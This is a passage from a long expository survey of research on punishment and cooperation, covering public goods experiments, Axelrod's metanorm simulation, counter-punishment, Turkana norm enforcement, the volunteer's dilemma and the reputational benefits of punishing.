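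Revenge accounts for part of antisocial punishment. Across the sixteen cities combined, people who had been fined in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had fined them, but they had reason to suspect high contributors. When players can see who fined them, they can retaliate directly, which is called counter-punishment. Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives, including resentment of do-gooders, a wish to come out ahead, and a dislike of anyone who behaves differently from the group.

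Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weak by a standard index. The second finding counts against the idea that people punish one another well precisely where courts and police are missing. Herrmann and colleagues think informal punishment works better alongside effective legal institutions. With sixteen groups of students, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the rule of law from that of other differences between cities such as Melbourne and Minsk.

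### Fourteen features at once

Most of these experiments changed only one or two features of the game, so they can't show whether a short game does more harm than a weak fine, or whether the answer depends on other features. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied fourteen features together. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The study also varied the marginal per-capita return, the price and strength of fines, and whether players could chat, reward one another or see what others had earned. A total of 7,100 people took part online, across 360 versions of the game. The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

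The experiment had two waves. The first covered 160 pairs of games once each to look for patterns, and the second repeated 20 new pairs 8 to 12 times each to check those patterns. Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment in the first wave and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second.

However, punishment lowered average earnings in both waves of Alsobay and colleagues' study. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything, with no fines or rewards, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. The second drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

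Part of the explanation may be that these groups cooperated well even without punishment. They contributed 73 per cent of their money without it, while Fehr and Gächter's subjects contributed 19 per cent among strangers and 38 per cent in fixed groups. When players already contribute three quarters of their money, punishment has less room to raise contributions, but players can waste just as much on it.

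The effect of punishment also varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, punishment reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in the version of the game where it did the most harm, and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the version where it helped most. These are the extremes of twenty noisy estimates, so they exaggerate the true range, but chance alone is unlikely to produce this much variation. Alsobay and colleagues attribute 37 per cent of the variation to real differences between the games.

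A statistical model fitted to the first wave predicted earnings with punishment in the second wave with 53 per cent less squared error than guessing the average every time. The pooled guesses of 53 academics reduced the error by 2 per cent and those of 500 laypeople by 5 per cent, and no individual forecaster beat the model.

Communication mattered most. The model's error grew by 60 per cent when the researchers scrambled the data on which groups could chat, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Punishment worked better in groups that could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that these groups could agree on what everyone should contribute and who should fine whom, which would keep them from fining some free riders three times and missing others. If so, chat helps with the second-order problem directly, although the experiment doesn't show what players used it for.

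The option to reward others also consistently made punishment work better. Other features helped in some games and hurt in others. For example, starting tokens in the common pot, so that players had to withdraw them, made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to withdraw all or nothing.

In the online games, longer play improved the results of punishment only when players could communicate. This is hard to reconcile with the fifty-round experiment, where groups gained from punishment without communicating. However, the online games lasted at most 30 rounds, and silent groups may need longer to recover what they spend on fines early on.

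The strength of the fine, measured as tokens removed per token spent, ranged from one to four but hardly improved the predictions. Experiments that vary only the strength tend to find that stronger fines raise contributions. Other features may outweigh strength when everything varies at once, or the model may have missed a real effect. Alsobay and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### Outside the laboratory

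*Science* published the experiment in April 2026. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warned of "a large gap" between such games and real settings like vaccination or recycling. He advised policymakers to run experiments in the setting they care about.

The philosopher Francesco Guala had gone further in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012). He accepted that the experiments reveal a real disposition to punish, but denied that they show how people sustain cooperation elsewhere. In the small societies without rulers that anthropologists describe, people mostly deal with free riders through gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which place little burden on the person using them. When a group uses harsher punishment, its members usually agree on it first, so that nobody bears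 the burden or the risk of revenge alone. Even the Turkana herders of Kenya, whose warriors beat men who desert on cattle raids, do it as a group. If Guala is right, the second-order problem is milder in ordinary life than in the laboratory, because people avoid the burdensome punishment that creates it.

Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016), in *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, ran cooperation games in a foraging society. Depending on the game, players could punish those who didn't cooperate, gain a good public image, or do both. Cooperation rose in every case, but average earnings rose significantly only when players could gain a good image but not punish.

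Gächter replied to Guala that successful punishment should be rare. Once people expect a fine for free riding, they contribute, and hardly anyone has to impose one. An anthropologist visiting a cooperative village would see little punishment whether the threat of it sustained cooperation or didn't exist. Experiments partly support this. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, fines became less frequent as contributions rose, yet contributions fell as soon as members could no longer punish.

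The reply works only for rules that people follow. To see what happens when someone breaks one, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis staged violations in the main underground station in Athens. Actors dropped litter in front of other passengers, or stood on the left of the escalator and blocked those who wanted to walk. Most passengers did nothing, but some objected even though they would probably never see the offender again. Passengers were much less likely to object to the littering, although it broke the better-known rule. Someone who speaks up on the escalator gets to walk past, but someone who confronts a litterer takes the same risk and gains only a slightly cleaner station.

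With Bettina Rockenbach, they later compared confronting a litterer with refusing to help that person shortly afterwards. People did both, but fewer confronted the offender when they could withhold help instead. Other strangers did not reward those who confronted offenders. In another experiment, published in 2016, bystanders were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, and they worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious. In the laboratory, by contrast, where fines are anonymous and have a fixed price, larger shortfalls in contributions bring larger fines.

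Public goods games may also mislead us about bystanders, because every contributor in them is a victim of the free rider. In *Do humans really punish altruistically*, victims of unfair treatment punished the offender but witnesses did not. The witnesses' feelings were closer to envy of the offender's gains than to moral anger. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that witnesses punish too, but two further samples suggested that people had wrongly predicted how they would feel. People may make the same mistake when they answer questionnaires about imagined free riders.

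In *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (2022), Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield found a similar pattern in 444 transgressions among the Mentawai, who grow crops on Siberut Island in Indonesia and have traditionally had no central authority. Victims and others with a grievance usually demanded payment. Uninvolved people sometimes helped the two sides reach a settlement, but they did not punish the offender in any of these cases. Deterrence can't explain the lack of third-party punishment, since all of these offences had already taken place.

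A Mentawai victim who obtains payment gets to keep it, so enforcing the rule can be worth the trouble.

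## Punishing those who fail to punish

Most people who confront a rule-breaker get no payment for it. A group could still give them a reason to act through second-order punishment, which means punishing anyone who lets a rule-breaker off. The political scientist Robert Axelrod coined "metanorm" for a rule that requires such punishment, and in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) he simulated a population that had one.

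### Axelrod's simulation

The simulation has twenty players, each with two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness. Boldness is how much risk of being seen a player will accept when breaking the rule, and vengefulness is the probability that a player punishes a violation they see (Galan and Izquierdo, *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, 2005). Each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, initially chosen at random.

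In each round, every player gets one chance to defect. The computer draws a number S between 0 and 1, the chance that any given other player will notice a defection, and the player defects if their boldness is greater than S. Defecting earns the player 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other nineteen. Anyone who notices can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector, and does so with a probability equal to their vengefulness.

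A generation lasts four rounds. Players who score at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies of themselves, players at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Occasional mutations alter the copies' traits.

Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three different ways, but he correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Vengeful players lose points by punishing and lenient players don't, so vengefulness declines. Once it is low, bold players do best.

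Axelrod then added the metanorm. If a player notices a defection and does not punish it, each of the other eighteen players has the same chance S of noticing this leniency. Those who notice can give up 2 points to make the lenient player lose 9, and their vengefulness again determines how likely they are to do so. In all five runs of this version, the norm was firmly in place after 100 generations. Axelrod concluded that a metanorm can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

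### A million generations

Nobody in 1986 had the computing power to run the simulation for much longer. Galan and Izquierdo ran each version 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had said. With the metanorm, the norm held in nearly every run after 100 generations but usually collapsed later. The starting conditions did not affect the long-term outcome, because mutations can eventually take the population from any state to any other.

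The norm is fragile even when everyone is fully vengeful. A player who defects gains 3 points and loses 9 points to each player who notices. If each of the nineteen others has a chance S of noticing, the defector loses 171S on average. Each of the others loses 1 point to the defection and an average of 2S to punishing it. The defector therefore ends up ahead of them by 4 − 169S, which is positive only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. In a population that has adapted to these payoffs, the only defections left are ones that hardly anyone sees.

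When S, the chance that a given player sees a defection, is small, few players see a failure to punish it either, because the same S applies to both. A player who ignores a defection saves 2 points and loses an average of 162S to the eighteen possible onlookers, so ignoring it is the better choice when S is below about 1.2 per cent. If boldness falls a little too far, lenient players start to do better than vengeful ones. As lenient players spread, leniency becomes even safer, and eventually boldness becomes advantageous again.

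The norm can also collapse by chance. When nobody defects for a while, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score and drifts at random, just as the share of punishers drifts in the three-strategy model once the defectors have gone. If vengefulness is low when someone next defects, the defector goes unpunished and others follow. Lowering the mutation rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent made the norm collapse sooner, because the population could drift further before a mutant defected.

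The result also depended on arbitrary details of Axelrod's model. Galan and Izquierdo tried three other rules for giving successful players more copies in the next generation, all as consistent with his idea as the rule he used. These rules added more randomness between generations, and the norm collapsed more easily. Under one of them, the long-run probability that the norm had collapsed was close to one.

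Axelrod's payoffs were extreme too. In a single round, a player can gain 3 points by defecting, but could in principle lose 171 for defecting and another 3,078 for not punishing other players' defections. People may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble as loudly at those who didn't complain. When Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the points lost by a player punished for not punishing and the points lost by whoever punished them, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.

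Raising the reward for defection from 3 points to 10, however, preserved the norm in almost all runs. Players then risk defecting when S is as high as 6.5 per cent, so more people see the defections, and more people catch anyone who ignores them. A metanorm may therefore work better for a rule that people often break than for one they almost always keep.

### The regress

In Axelrod's simulation, a single trait governs both kinds of punishment, so no player can punish defectors while leaving it to others to punish those who don't. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last if players could do this, because those who followed the norm without fully enforcing it would do better than those who fully enforced it.

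Punishing those who fail to punish repeats the second-order problem at a higher level. If members have to fine those who fail to punish, some will leave that to others, and the group then needs a third order of punishment to deal with them, then a fourth, and so on. Wherever the series stops, members who punish at the last order do so at a loss, and nobody penalises those who don't. Selfish players would therefore not punish at that order, and by the same backward reasoning as in the public goods game, every order below it would fail in turn.

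The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson proposed a solution in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They considered a single strategy that punishes defectors, people who fail to punish defectors, people who fail to punish those people, and so on. Anyone who fails to punish at any level becomes a target, so there is no last level at which people can shirk without being punished.

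In the earlier group of ten, a member gained 16.8 tokens by not contributing but lost 27 if all nine others imposed a fine. Under this strategy, a member who declines to fine an offender saves one token but loses the same 27. A member therefore does better by both contributing and punishing, as long as nearly everyone else follows the strategy. A member who followed it among nine defectors would spend 9 tokens a round without deterring anyone.

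The same reasoning applies if the rule is useless, which is why Boyd and Richerson's title includes "anything else". If the group requires each member to burn 20 tokens every round, burning them is still better than losing 27, and fining someone who refuses is still better than becoming the next target.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce such a rule. Groups of four played a public goods game in which contributing didn't benefit the group. In one version, each member received a quarter of a unit for every unit contributed, so the group only got its money back. In another, each member received a fifth of a unit, so the group lost 20 per cent of what its members contributed.

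| Average contribution per round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Group breaks even | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Group loses a fifth | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Contributors did most of the punishing, and most punishment targeted people who contributed less than the others. In the wasteful version, the option to punish left each player 10.8 units poorer by the end, before counting the fines.

Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions for the wasteful game to new participants and paid them for guessing how most others would judge each possible contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Some had also seen a record of 19 rounds played with punishment, and the more fines it contained, the more strongly they condemned contributing nothing. Punishment may therefore preserve people's belief that a rule is right,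 as well as their obedience to it.

The experiment at least partly supports Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can uphold a harmful rule, since contributions remained low. It doesn't test their answer to the regress, because nobody could single out the players who had failed to punish.

### Copying the majority

Boyd came to doubt that answer. In *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), he and Joseph Henrich called the infinite series of punishments cogent but said it "seems like a mathematical trick". They asked whether people really punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and proposed an explanation that doesn't require an infinite series.

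People in their model copy whoever is most successful, but they also have some tendency to copy whatever most others do. Each order of punishment is a separate habit, so a person can fine defectors without fining the lenient, or the other way round. If p is the share of people with a given habit, it changes from one period to the next by

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)βΔb + α(2p − 1)].

Here Δb is how much better off people are with the habit than without it, β is a constant that keeps βΔb between −1 and 1, and α is the weight people put on copying the majority. The last term is positive whenever more than half the population has the habit, so conformity can preserve a habit that lowers the payoff of those who have it, as long as the loss isn't too large.

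Conformity can't plausibly preserve contributions without punishment. A contributor gives up the full contribution every round, so α, the weight on conformity, would have to be more than one half. At that level, people would never abandon a common habit for a better one, and their culture would never change.

Punishing is much easier to preserve because, as in the model of conflict between groups, members who all mean to contribute have only mistakes to punish. Let N be the size of the group, e the chance of a mistake, φ the cost of imposing a fine and ρ the loss to the person fined. First-order punishment then lowers a member's payoff by about Neφ per round. Second-order punishment is necessary only if someone fails to contribute by mistake and someone else then fails to punish it by mistake, so it lowers the payoff by about (Ne)²φ. Each further order multiplies the loss by Ne again. The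 smallest weight on conformity that preserves punishment at order i is approximately

α = (eφ/ρ)(Ne)^(i−1).

In groups of ten that make mistakes 2 per cent of the time and pay one token to remove three, this gives:

| Habit | Smallest weight on copying the majority |
|---|---|
| Contributing, with no punishment | 50% |
| Punishing defectors | 0.67% |
| Punishing those who don't punish defectors | 0.13% |
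| Punishing those who don't punish them in turn | 0.03% |

However weak the tendency to conform, it is strong enough to sustain punishment at some order. Once most people punish at that order, self-interest leads them to punish at the order below, since anyone who fails to do so is fined. The same reasoning applies at each lower order, until contributing is also in each person's interest. In this example, even a weight of 1 per cent on copying the majority would preserve first-order punishment directly, so the group would not need a metanorm.

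The series shrinks quickly only if mistakes are rare relative to the size of the group. With these error rates, somebody fails to contribute in about 18 per cent of rounds in a group of ten, and in 87 per cent of rounds in a group of a hundred. In the larger group, second-order punishers therefore need to punish almost as often as first-order punishers. Large groups would need more careful members, stronger conformity or many more orders of punishment.

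The fines must also be large enough to make contributing worthwhile, although conformity can make up for part of a shortfall. Henrich and Boyd suggest that conformity may be why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify.

Conformity preserves whatever is already common, including a population in which nobody contributes or punishes. Henrich and Boyd therefore need a separate explanation for how cooperation spreads, and they propose that people in unsuccessful groups imitate their more prosperous neighbours. Groups compete in a similar way in the model that Boyd and his colleagues published two years later, except that there they fight.

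### Revenge in the laboratory

A metanorm works only if people aim second-order punishment at those who failed to punish, but they might aim it at the punishers instead. In most of the experiments described so far, players never learned who had fined them, so they could do either only by guessing.

In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) gave punished players a chance to retaliate. Players in groups of four contributed and fined one another as usual, then learned who had fined them and could pay to fine those people back. When groups changed every round, players retaliated against a quarter of the 136 fines, and more than half of those retaliations were exactly as large as the original fine.

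The chance to retaliate undid most of what punishment usually achieves. In the last round, strangers contributed an average of 1.8 of their 20 tokens without punishment and 3.1 when they could both punish and retaliate. In a comparison session with punishment but no retaliation, they contributed 9.3. Nikiforakis found that people were less willing to punish when the target could hit back. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) add that anger leads people to punish free riders, and also leads free riders to retaliate unless they feel guilty.

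Players in Nikiforakis's experiment could not fine people who had failed to punish, so a metanorm had no chance to form. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated the two uses of second-order punishment by controlling what players knew. They had 120 students in Rennes play twenty rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups had the usual single chance to fine one another in each round. The others had a second chance, after learning either who had fined them, or who had fined everybody else, or both. Out of 20 tokens, the average contributions were:

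| | Players don't learn who fined them | Players learn who fined them |
|---|---|---|
| Players don't learn who fined others | 15.5 | 7.2 |
| Players learn who fined others | 16.2 | 10.6 |

Players retaliated against those who had fined them and also fined group members who had punished others less than average. The chance to retaliate lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens when players knew only who had fined them, and by 5.6 when they had full information. Information about who had punished others raised contributions by 0.7 or 3.4 tokens, but neither increase was statistically significant. With only six groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

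Withholding names did not stop revenge completely. Players who knew only about fines on others still targeted the heaviest punishers, presumably guessing that these people had fined them too. When players learned only who had fined them, they earned 19.9 tokens a round, about as much as if everyone had kept all their money and nobody had punished.

Having more opportunities to punish does not necessarily help. Denant-Boemont and colleagues gave some groups five chances per round, with full information about every earlier fine, so that players could punish those who failed to punish non-punishers. Contributions averaged 9.9 tokens, and players assigned an average of 4.1 punishment points each per round, compared with 1.5 points in the ordinary game. They earned less than the 20 tokens they could have had by doing nothing.

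In Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006), *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*, players were even less interested in fining those who had been lenient. According to their working paper, *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, 128 students at Brown University saw after every third round how much each player had fined low, average and high contributors, and could fine one another on that basis alone. In one version they saw this information for their own group of four, and in the other for all sixteen people in the session.

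Players who had punished anyone were more likely to receive a second-order fine than those who had punished nobody. In the version where players saw their own group, each dollar a player had taken from a low contributor drew 6 to 7 cents in second-order fines, and each dollar taken from the highest contributor drew 17 to 19 cents. Free riders who had been fined tended to fine those who punish free riders, while high contributors fined antisocial punishers.

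Second-order fines discouraged people from punishing either cooperators or free riders. Antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, disappeared by the last round in every session, which is a benefit because it does so much damage elsewhere. Players also punished free riders less than in earlier experiments without second-order punishment. The published article reports that contributions and efficiency were slightly higher overall, but not significantly.

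The students in Rennes may have fined non-punishers more because they could identify them more easily. Within a single round, they knew who had free-ridden and who had failed to punish it. In the sixteen-person version at Brown, a player who had fined nobody might have failed to punish free riders or might have been in a group without any.

Clearer information doesn't seem to be enough. In three experiments published in 2008, Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay found that participants did not punish people who had failed to punish, or think better of punishers than of non-punishers, even when the non-punishers were clearly unwilling to act. The participants did support people who rewarded cooperators, so it may be possible to rely on rewards instead.

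### Cowards and their age-mates

The Turkana, the Kenyan herders who beat deserters as a group, have an established rule about who should punish whom, unlike students who meet for an hour. They number about a million, and a few hundred warriors at a time raid neighbouring groups for cattle. Each warrior has about a 1 per cent chance of dying on a raid, so the temptation to hang back or go home is strong.

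In 2011, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd published a study of 88 of these raids. They found that some warriors deserted or behaved as cowards, and that the community punished them with beatings and fines, without a central authority to order it. They took this as evidence that punishment can sustain large-scale cooperation among men who are mostly neither relatives nor close acquaintances.

Nicolas Baumard and Pierre Liénard objected that the punishers may have been acting in their own interests. A coward endangers the men fighting beside him, so those who beat him later could be victims rather than disinterested enforcers. This bears on whether people punish on behalf of strangers, but it doesn't remove the second-order problem, because even a victim would do best to let the other victims carry out the beating.

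In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (2017), Mathew told 70 Turkana adults about a warrior who saw another man hide during a raid. In one version, the warrior reported the coward to his age-mates, a close-knit group of men born within a few years of one another, and they beat the coward together. In the other, he did nothing. Mathew asked the adults whether the warrior had acted rightly, whether they would criticise him, whether anything should be done to him, and whether they would help him or let him marry their daughter.

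The respondents were much more likely to disapprove of the warrior who did nothing. They similarly disapproved of a man who ignored his wife's adultery. The Turkana therefore have a metanorm, at least as an opinion. Most of the laboratory experiments did not find even this among students.

Turkana participants disapproved even more of people who punished badly than of people who failed to punish. Another 60 adults heard about a warrior who had a coward beaten too severely, and about one who had an innocent man beaten. They judged both more harshly than the warrior who did nothing, and the one who punished an innocent man most harshly. Mathew points out that the comparison is not quite fair, because two of these men committed violence and the third only failed to act. But the result suggests that a Turkana warrior who is unsure of the facts risks less disapproval by keeping quiet.

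The rules also cover who may punish and how. According to Mathew's appendix to the study, respondents usually judged it wrong to beat a coward without consulting his age-mates, or for a different age group to beat him after his own had refused. They had no such objection to a man who organised a beating after only hearing about the cowardice from others. So the right to punish isn't limited to those the coward endangered, although this is evidence of what people approve of, not of who actually does the beating.

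Such rules could prevent much of the revenge that ruined cooperation in Rennes. In further stories, respondents disapproved more of a warrior who retaliated against a deserved punishment than of one who retaliated against an undeserved one. They still thought punishing had consequences, because they expected a coward to be more willing to help a warrior in the future who had spared him.

Mathew suggests that students punish punishers because they grew up with courts and police, which leave little need for informal rules about punishment. The comparison of sixteen cities fits this explanation poorly, since antisocial punishment was heavier where the rule of law was weaker. But all of those cities were in states, and a society whose state enforces its laws badly may be quite different from one that has long managed without a state.

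Mathew found no reported case of anyone directly punishing a man for failing to punish. She offers two possible reasons. Clear failures may be rare or hard to detect, particularly if the age-mates act together. Or milder consequences may be enough to make men take part, since joining a beating is less dangerous than fighting in a raid. An anthropologist would have no incident to record if a father refused to let a man who hadn't taken part marry his daughter, or if a neighbour refused to help him.

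## When punishing pays the punisher

Some punishment needs no metanorm because it leaves the punisher better off anyway. For example, a Mentawai victim who keeps the payment benefits from punishing.

### One punisher may be enough

Each contributor in the four-player game faced a volunteer's dilemma, because they gained by punishing but gained more if someone else did it. Diekmann's model gives the probability that nobody punishes, assuming the players are selfish, identical and unable to communicate.

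Let c be the cost of acting, b the benefit to each player if at least one of them acts, and n the number of players. Each player acts with probability p. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who waits gets b unless the n − 1 others all wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). If acting were the better choice, everyone would act, and then waiting would be better. So p can settle only where the two are equally good:

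b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)], which gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b.

The chance that all n players wait is (1 − p)^n, so

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a tenth of what it brings each player, the results are:

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

In a group of any size, a player is indifferent between punishing and waiting only when the chance that all the others wait is exactly c/b, here 10 per cent. In a pair, each player therefore waits 10 per cent of the time, and nobody punishes 1 per cent of the time. In a large group, each player almost always waits, and the chance that nobody punishes rises towards 10 per cent but never exceeds it. Larger groups are thus less likely to produce a punisher, but they still do so most of the time if c is small relative to b. In the four-player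 game, where c is half of b for the three contributors, nobody punishes 35 per cent of the time.

Experiments support the prediction that each victim pays less often in a larger group, but not the prediction that the chance of anyone paying falls. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, repeated the theft experiment with two or five victims, any of whom could pay 25 units to recover the 50 units each had lost. The formula predicts that a victim will pay 50 per cent of the time in a pair and 16 per cent in a group of five, and the students paid 47 and 24 per cent of the time. At those rates, at least one victim would pay in about 72 per cent of thefts with two victims and 75 per cent with five, whereas the formula predicts a fall from 75 to 58 per cent. The experiment found no significant difference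 between the two group sizes.

People usually volunteer less in larger groups, but the groups don't fail more often, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that large groups failed less often than small ones. They attribute this to random variation in people's choices. If everyone has some chance of volunteering on a whim, a large group nearly always contains someone who does.

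Some people also want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), everyone in a group received a 10-dollar bonus except one unlucky member. Any of the others could compensate that person by giving up 1 or 4 dollars, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered at the first possible instant, and the share was highest when helping cost 1 dollar and the volunteer's name would be announced. If 15 per cent of people are this eager, the chance that a random group contains at least one of them is 80 per cent for a group of ten and 99 per cent for a group of thirty. Punishing probably attracts fewer eager volunteers than helping does. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026), 2,010 British and American adults played six economic games, and the most common strategy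 was never to punish.

The volunteer's dilemma also changes what evolutionary models predict. In the three-strategy model, punishers could never gain on cooperators, because fines did not turn defectors into contributors during play. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, assumes that defectors start contributing once fines make it worthwhile. In one example, a punisher spends 1 unit on a fine of 3 and gets back 3 units from the target's later contributions. A non-punisher does better than the punisher if someone else in the group punishes, and worse if nobody does. The two do equally well when two thirds of the population punishes, so neither drives out the other. Raihani and Bshary (2011), in *The Evolution of Punishment in n-Player Public Goods Games*, had also treated punishment as a volunteer's dilemma. Roberts's result requires the same people to play together long enough for punishers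 to earn back what they spent, and the model leaves out antisocial punishment.

### When one member can punish more cheaply

When punishing costs every member of a group the same, they have no way of telling whose turn it is. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, found that if punishing costs one member less than the others, groups leave it to that member without communicating. In the 2018 experiment, some groups had one victim who could recover the money for 25 units, while the others had to pay 35. In the last five of fifteen rounds, the lower-cost victim paid 90 per cent of the time in pairs and 84 per cent in groups of five, and the others hardly ever paid. When all victims faced the same cost, the figures were 52 per cent in pairs and 23 per cent in groups of five.

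Diekmann and Przepiorka had found the same in their experiment with three victims, even when the cheapest punisher still lost money by punishing. The last two columns show how often players stole once they faced a penalty for it:

| | Thefts punished, equal costs | Thefts punished, one cheaper punisher | Stealing, equal costs | Stealing, one cheaper punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pays | 73% | 81% | 39% | 21% |
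| Punishing loses money | 44% | 60% | 63% | 41% |

A slightly lower cost can't make a selfish player punish at a loss, so the cost difference in the bottom row probably works mainly by singling out one player as the one to punish the free rider.

Game theory does not clearly predict that the victim who loses least by punishing will be the one to punish. Suppose two victims each recover 50 units if either punishes, and punishing takes 25 units from one and 35 from the other. If both choose at random, each has to punish just often enough to leave the other indifferent between punishing and waiting. The victim who would lose 35 is indifferent when the other punishes 30 per cent of the time, and the victim who would lose 25 is indifferent when the other punishes 50 per cent of the time. The victim with less to lose should therefore punish less often, but real players did the reverse. Myatt and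 Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that when players revise their choices over time, the one who ends up punishing can also be someone who loses relatively more by it. And if a group leaves all its punishing to one strong member, nobody else is in the habit of punishing when that member is away or is the one who broke the rule.

### Being trusted for punishing

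Punishers may also gain from people who were not involved. In a 2006 study by the psychologist Pat Barclay, undergraduates played a public goods game with punishment and then a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The students rated people who had punished free riders as more trustworthy and more worthy of respect. But they sent these punishers more money only after a public goods game of several rounds, and punishing anyone other than a free rider brought no benefit.

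In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) explain why it might make sense to trust a punisher. Some people do best by honouring trust, for instance because they expect to deal with the same partners again, and others do best by abusing it. Punishing should be less of a burden for trustworthy people, because they have more to gain from a victim's gratitude and more partners who would protect them from revenge.

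Suppose that accepting every stranger as a partner would bring an average gain of 1 from the trustworthy ones and an average loss of 2 from the exploitative ones, so refusing them all is better. Now suppose that punishing is a small burden for 40 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploitative ones, and that only these people punish. Accepting the punishers brings 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and accepting the rest brings 0.6 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2. The best choice is therefore to accept only punishers, and the prospect of being accepted can make punishing worthwhile. This creates no regress, because someone who trusts a punisher gains by doing so, whereas the second-order rewards that Kiyonari and Barclay studied leave the giver with less.

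Jordan and colleagues tested the model online. Participants could pay to fine a stranger who had refused to share money with someone else, or could share money themselves, or had both options. They then received money in a trust game from a person who knew what they had done. These are the differences, in percentage points, between those who acted and those who did not:

| | Extra money others sent them | Extra money they returned |
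|---|---|---|
| Punished, had no chance to help | 16 | 8 |
| Punished, also had a chance to help | 4 | about 0 |
| Helped, had no chance to punish | 39 | 25 |
| Helped, also had a chance to punish | 37 | 22 |

Punishers were trusted more and were more trustworthy, but only when helping was not an option. Participants seem to have expected this, since 41 per cent punished when they could not help, compared with 30 per cent when they could.

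Later experiments found less benefit from punishing. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran three experiments on punishing and two on helping. Observers entrusted helpers with about 60 per cent of their money and non-helpers with about 30 per cent. Punishers and non-punishers each received about half. In one experiment, punishers received 7 percentage points less than non-punishers, although they returned about as much.

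People can fine others out of spite or rivalry as easily as out of a sense of fairness. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tried to rule out rivalry by making each fine cost the punisher as much as the target, so that nobody could gain an advantage over the target by punishing. Bystanders preferred whoever had spent more on fines and trusted that person with more money, but they more strongly preferred whoever had spent more on help. People spent more on fines when a bystander would find out. Having to compete to be chosen by the bystander had no clear further effect, and 58 per cent did not punish at all.

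Who punishes also matters. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants were more willing to play a trust game with someone who had punished on another person's behalf than with a victim who had punished, but 82 per cent preferred third parties who compensated the victim. Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021) found the same preference in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, across 24 studies with 21,296 people, even among observers who were punitive themselves.

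Punishers can benefit without being liked if people are careful not to cross them. In the simulations in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, a fine makes a free rider contribute later only in groups that include the person who imposed it, so the punisher shares in much of the benefit. *Both Loved and Feared* reports that people see punishers as both likeable and formidable, but suggests that only dominant individuals may be able to profit from this.

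### Refusing to help

Imposing a fine takes effort, while refusing a favour saves it. In a 2004 article in *Nature*, Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd built a model on this difference. People first decide whether to contribute to a group project. Over many later rounds, they can help whichever member is in need. "Shunners" contribute to the project and help everyone except those who didn't contribute.

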